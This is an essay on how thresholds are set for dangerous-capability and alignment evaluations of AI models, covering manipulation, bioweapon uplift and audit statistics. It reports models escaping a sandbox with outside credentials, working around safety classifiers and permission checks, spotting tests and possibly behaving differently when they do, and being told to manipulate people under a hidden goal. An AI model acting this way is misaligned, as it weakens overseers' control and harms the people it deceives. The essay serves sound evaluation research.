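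A related weakness is that a model on an Angoff panel might overestimate the ability of the borderline candidate it has to imagine. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), models stood in for people answering a questionnaire about using computers and mobile devices. On the computer questions, people chose the lowest of the four categories in 21.5% of their answers and the models in 0.18%. The models' average level was 2.72 on the Rasch scale, compared with 0.31 for people. A panel member who imagined borderline candidates as this able would set the pass mark too high. The models' answers were still of some use for improving the test, because they flagged mostly the same questions for review as people's answers did.

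### When reaching the mark is bad news

Suppose the 40 systems in the table are models, the score measures their ability to defraud people by telephone, and the 20 "acceptable" agents are the 20 models that are actually dangerous. The third column now counts dangerous models that the test misses. If missing one is five times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted error totals for the three pass marks are 11, 18 and 36, so the best mark is 0.84. The scores haven't changed, but the best mark has moved from the highest of the three to the lowest because the other type of error now counts more.

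The same reasoning works for a single model. If p is the probability that a model has reached a standard, it should pass when

p > cost of a false pass / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false fail).

If a false pass is five times as bad as a false fail, a company should release an agent only if it is more than 83% sure that the agent is good enough. If missing a danger is five times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should treat a model as dangerous once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 17%. If missing a danger is 99 times as bad, that probability falls to 1%. The one-sided test therefore has to be reversed, so that the developer needs evidence that the model is below the capability threshold.

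A dispute about Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, illustrates the difference. Anthropic has a threshold for models that double the pace of its own AI progress, and it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the estimated speed-up was 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Because the interval includes values on both sides of 2, an agent with those figures would fail a product's pass mark of 2, but a cautious developer would still lack the evidence it needs that the speed-up is below 2. The day after the release, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

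When the score measures a dangerous ability, the harsh simulator's error also becomes riskier than the lenient one's. The lenient simulator overrated agent D, so the company would have released it too soon. The same error in a test of a dangerous ability would make the model look closer to the threshold than it was, and the developer would add safeguards early. The harsh simulator underrated agent E, an error that could put an unsafe model on the market if the ability were dangerous.

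A lenient simulator can therefore serve as a cautious screen. If every model that truly reaches the threshold also reaches it in simulation, the developer can clear the models that score below it and give the rest a better test. The developer does not need to know the size of the simulator's error, but does need evidence that, for the ability in question, the error never makes a dangerous model look safe. Simulated customers have erred in both directions, so their results do not show whether a simulated fraud victim would make a model look more or less capable than it is.

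The screen must also be able to clear some models. If every capable model scores near the maximum, all of them go on to further testing and the screen saves no work.

### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's early tests of persuasion used another model as the target. In MakeMePay, which OpenAI reported in 2024, the tested model played a con artist and GPT-4o played the victim, and testers recorded how often GPT-4o paid. In MakeMeSay, the tested model tried to get another model to say a secret word without making it suspicious. Such games are easy to repeat, and they may rank models well. But the payment rate depends on how trusting GPT-4o is in the victim's role, and a more suspicious victim would lower it for every model. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework.

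Anthropic has kept a threshold for manipulation and still uses simulated targets. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish, choosing targets systematically, with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

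Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the test. The model runs a campaign lasting several simulated weeks on imitation social media platforms, where it can open accounts, post and check how its posts perform. The environment also bans accounts and limits how often they can post, to see whether the model can recover. In one scenario the aim is to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it is to inflame divisions between demographic groups. Claude models play the users whom the campaign targets. Anthropic tests a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests, because the threshold concerns what the model could do if its safeguards failed. A rubric gives up to 32 points, and these are the median scores over eight attempts at the hardest level:

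| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The scores were close to the highest the environment can measure, so the test no longer separates models near the threshold. Success with simulated users also does not establish that real people would come to trust the model or keep the beliefs it gave them. The fully trained version refused both tasks.

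Anthropic is right that the test cannot show that Mythos 5.1 has reached Tier 2. But a cautious judgement needs evidence that the model has *not* reached it, and an inconclusive result does not provide that. Anthropic handles doubt differently in biology, where it treats its recent models as having reached the lower threshold because it is hard to be sure that they have not. The uncertainty is of the same kind in both cases, though there may be good reasons for treating it differently, such as the severity of the harm or the safeguards available.

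Low scores on the campaign test could also mislead, because a model could score low and still be effective if simulated users were harder to manipulate than people. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic judged the helpful-only version to be well below the capability needed for an autonomous operation, but in the later table Opus 5 is only 2.5 points behind Mythos 5.1 in the second scenario. Part of this judgement avoids the problem, because Tier 2 requires all of the listed abilities. A model that cannot keep its accounts running or adapt to a ban falls short of Tier 2 however persuasive people would find it. Reporting operational and interpersonal skills separately would show which had kept a model below the threshold.

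Google DeepMind has tested manipulation with real people. In 2025 it added a threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework for models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways likely to cause severe harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the studies behind Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and gave each a question about public policy, investment or food supplements. Participants stated a view, then either talked to the model or read a set of cards that favoured one side, and then stated their view again. They could also act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

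The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. One group talked to a version instructed to use manipulative techniques, and another to a version given only the goal and instructed not to deceive. Among people whose initial investment choice went against the model's goal, 65% changed sides after talking to the version told to manipulate, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. For food supplements, the figures were 55% and 46%, and the version not told to manipulate did no better than the cards. Results in India also mostly differed from those in the two Western countries, so a threshold based on how many people change their minds would need to specify the people and the subject.

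Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations on public policy between the model and simulated people, who were either well or poorly informed and either resistant or accepting. A language-model judge counted replies containing any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. The researchers had checked the judge against 5,401 annotations by crowd workers.

| Instructions to the model | Replies with cues, real people | Replies with cues, simulated people |
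|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Given only a goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |

With simulated people, the two sets of instructions rank in the same order as with real people, but both rates are more than twice as high. Under a 20% limit for models not told to manipulate, Gemini 3 Pro would have passed with real people and failed with simulated ones. The simulation therefore erred on the side of caution in this study, overstating how often the model uses manipulative cues.

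Simulated people would not necessarily be a cautious test of how far a model can change minds. On public policy, the share of replies with manipulative cues more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate, but the effects on participants' beliefs and actions did not differ significantly. Participants who met appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position. This is a correlation, and the model may have used such appeals more on people who were resisting it.

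The most direct evidence on whether simulated targets are easier to persuade than people comes from Chen's matchmaking service, where simulated customers responded to sales pitches far more readily than real ones. If that held for political manipulation, a model that failed to manipulate simulated targets would probably fail with people too. But simulated targets may recognise well-known tricks that would fool many people, or stay alert through a campaign of several weeks while people tire. Developers could check which group is easier to manipulate by running the same conversations with simulated targets and people, as Akbulut and colleagues did for cues, and comparing the changes in belief.

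### Biological weapons

A model reaches CB-1, Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Three automated tests contribute to the judgement, each with a cut-off for a notable result.

| Automated test | Cut-off | Mythos 5.1 |
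|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on obtaining a virus | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | all five criteria for all ten pathogens | one pathogen |

The 0.221 figure for the Virology Capabilities Test is the average score of human experts, so it is norm-referenced in Glaser's terms, while the CB-1 threshold is criterion-referenced. A score above the experts' average is a reason for concern, but it does not measure how much the model could help a novice.

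The models are so far above this cut-off that errors in their scores hardly affect whether they exceed it. When Anthropic recently revised the way it runs the test, the order of two older models reversed. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old version, compared with 0.55 and 0.59 under the new one. All four scores are more than twice the cut-off, so both models exceed it under either version. An evaluation can therefore rank two models incorrectly and still give the same verdict on each.

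The DNA test has a more serious fault. Anthropic warns that the test's automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus. Neither a low nor a high score therefore reliably shows whether a model has the dangerous capability. Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

Experts in biological and chemical defence also tested Mythos 5.1 by trying to plan catastrophic scenarios with it. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded from all the evidence that the model may cross the CB-1 threshold, and it applies the corresponding safeguards.

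CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it could replace one of the few specialists in the world whose expertise a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic also uses automated tests here, including an RNA sequence design test that 57 skilled people had taken. It also asked five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in language models, to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease in 16 hours. Independent graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant specialists from those without, and the best team without a specialist beat a team with one on every measure. Still, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

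The CB-2 judgement has no numerical cut-off, and Mowshowitz criticises this in the case of Mythos 5.2. In a similar exercise, graders estimated that the work done by Mythos 5.2's users would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision and doubts that the method will detect a sudden advance before it happens.

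Developers could partly answer this criticism by using an Angoff panel, one of the examiners' methods, which doesn't need a model known to have crossed the threshold. Before an exercise, experts could estimate how feasible the plans would be if teams had a model that only just met the CB-2 definition. Their estimates would be rough, but the developer would have committed to a number before seeing the result. The contrasting-groups method will not work, because it needs some models known to have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's only reference points are below it.

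### A trial in a real laboratory

CB-1 depends on what novices can do with a model's help, which neither a benchmark nor a panel of experts measures directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no experience of laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks based on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols or training in the techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet only. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

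The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the models may have cut novices' chance of success by about three quarters, more than doubled it or made no difference.

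Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the novices would succeed with models and 12% without. Both figures were much too high. Four of 77 attempts with models succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for the success rate and excludes 27%. The trial does not exclude the forecasters' prediction that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25. If a threshold required a quarter of such novices to complete the core tasks within eight weeks, the result would be good evidence that mid-2025 models were below it. The trial could not show whether models met a threshold of doubling a novice's chances, because with so few successes in either group it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

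Other results leaned towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the data, and estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

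Benchmarks had suggested a much larger effect. OpenAI's o3, which was in the trial, had scored about 0.44 on the Virology Capabilities Test, twice the experts' average. A model can therefore score well above Anthropic's cut-off for a notable result without raising novices' laboratory success enough for a trial of this size to detect. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, much as members of the public did worse on medical questions than the chatbots they consulted. For these models and novices, the benchmark seems to have overstated the risk.

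The trial cannot show that later models are safe. Mythos 5.1 came out more than a year after the trial ended and is far more capable than the models tested. Users may also have become better at getting help from models; in the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, or as an estimate for models connected to specialised biology tools. The trial also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and joining the separate steps into one project. It may have made success too easy in some respects, but it may also have underestimated what a skilled user could get from a model, so it is hard to tell in which direction the result is wrong overall.

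### Alignment audits with simulated users

Developers also want to know whether a model would deceive its users, resist oversight or cooperate with someone trying to misuse it. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free set of tools for testing this. An "auditor" model plays the user and invents the results of tool calls, and a judge model scores the conversation for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic first tried it on 14 leading models, giving the auditor 111 short descriptions of situations to explore. Anthropic has included Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

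An average score from such an audit does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Researchers choose situations that are likely to provoke bad behaviour, and according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the version that Anthropic uses, the auditor can rewind a conversation and try again. This is a sensible way to find faults, but ordinary users bring a different mix of situations and lack the auditor's abilities. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 appropriately reports the results as comparisons, with the model showing slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Opus 5 and less than Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5.

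Mythos 5.1 did better in the audit than Mythos 5, but Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It did so because it was less certain after incidents in which models had behaved badly during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic designed Petri so that the judge brings the most concerning transcripts to human reviewers. The reviewers can reject false alarms, but they learn little about misbehaviour that the judge missed. Suppose a judge flags 40 of 2,000 conversations and reviewers confirm 30. If they also read 300 of the other 1,960 at random and find no misbehaviour, the 95% upper limit for the rate of missed cases is about 1%, or 20 conversations, so the true total could be as high as 50. When the behaviour is dangerous, the missed cases matter most, so a developer needs to have people read a random sample of the conversations that the judge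 passed.

An agent that recognises a test creates a problem that more human reading will not solve. If it recognises a share a of the test conversations, the rate of bad behaviour in the test is

observed rate = a × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − a) × rate when it does not.

The developer mainly wants to know the rate when the agent does not recognise a test, because that is probably closer to its behaviour in real use. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a Help Net Security report, describes how Anthropic placed models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more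 often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

If Mythos 5.2 had recognised half of the scenarios and behaved perfectly in those, its rate in the other half would have been 6.2%. If it had recognised 85% of them, its rate in the rest would have been about 21%, the same as for Mythos 5.1, and the whole improvement would have come from recognising the test. That is an extreme assumption, and nothing in the results shows it is true. Recognition could also have raised the rate, because most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, and a model that suspected a test might have concluded that its testers wanted it to escape. The measured rates could therefore be too high or too low, and because models differ in how often they recognise tests, even their ranking could be wrong.

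Counting the conversations in which a model mentions a test is not enough to determine *a*, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Simulated users probably make tests easier to recognise. A capable agent may well notice the same signs that gave away the simulated shoppers in Google's study.

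Monitoring a model's real work largely avoids this problem. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it examined, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with those checks switched off. At 0.01%, ten million completions would include 1,000 such cases. This is an absolute rate from real use, but it covers only what the monitor caught among Anthropic's own staff. Monitoring also comes too late to help decide whether to let staff use the model.
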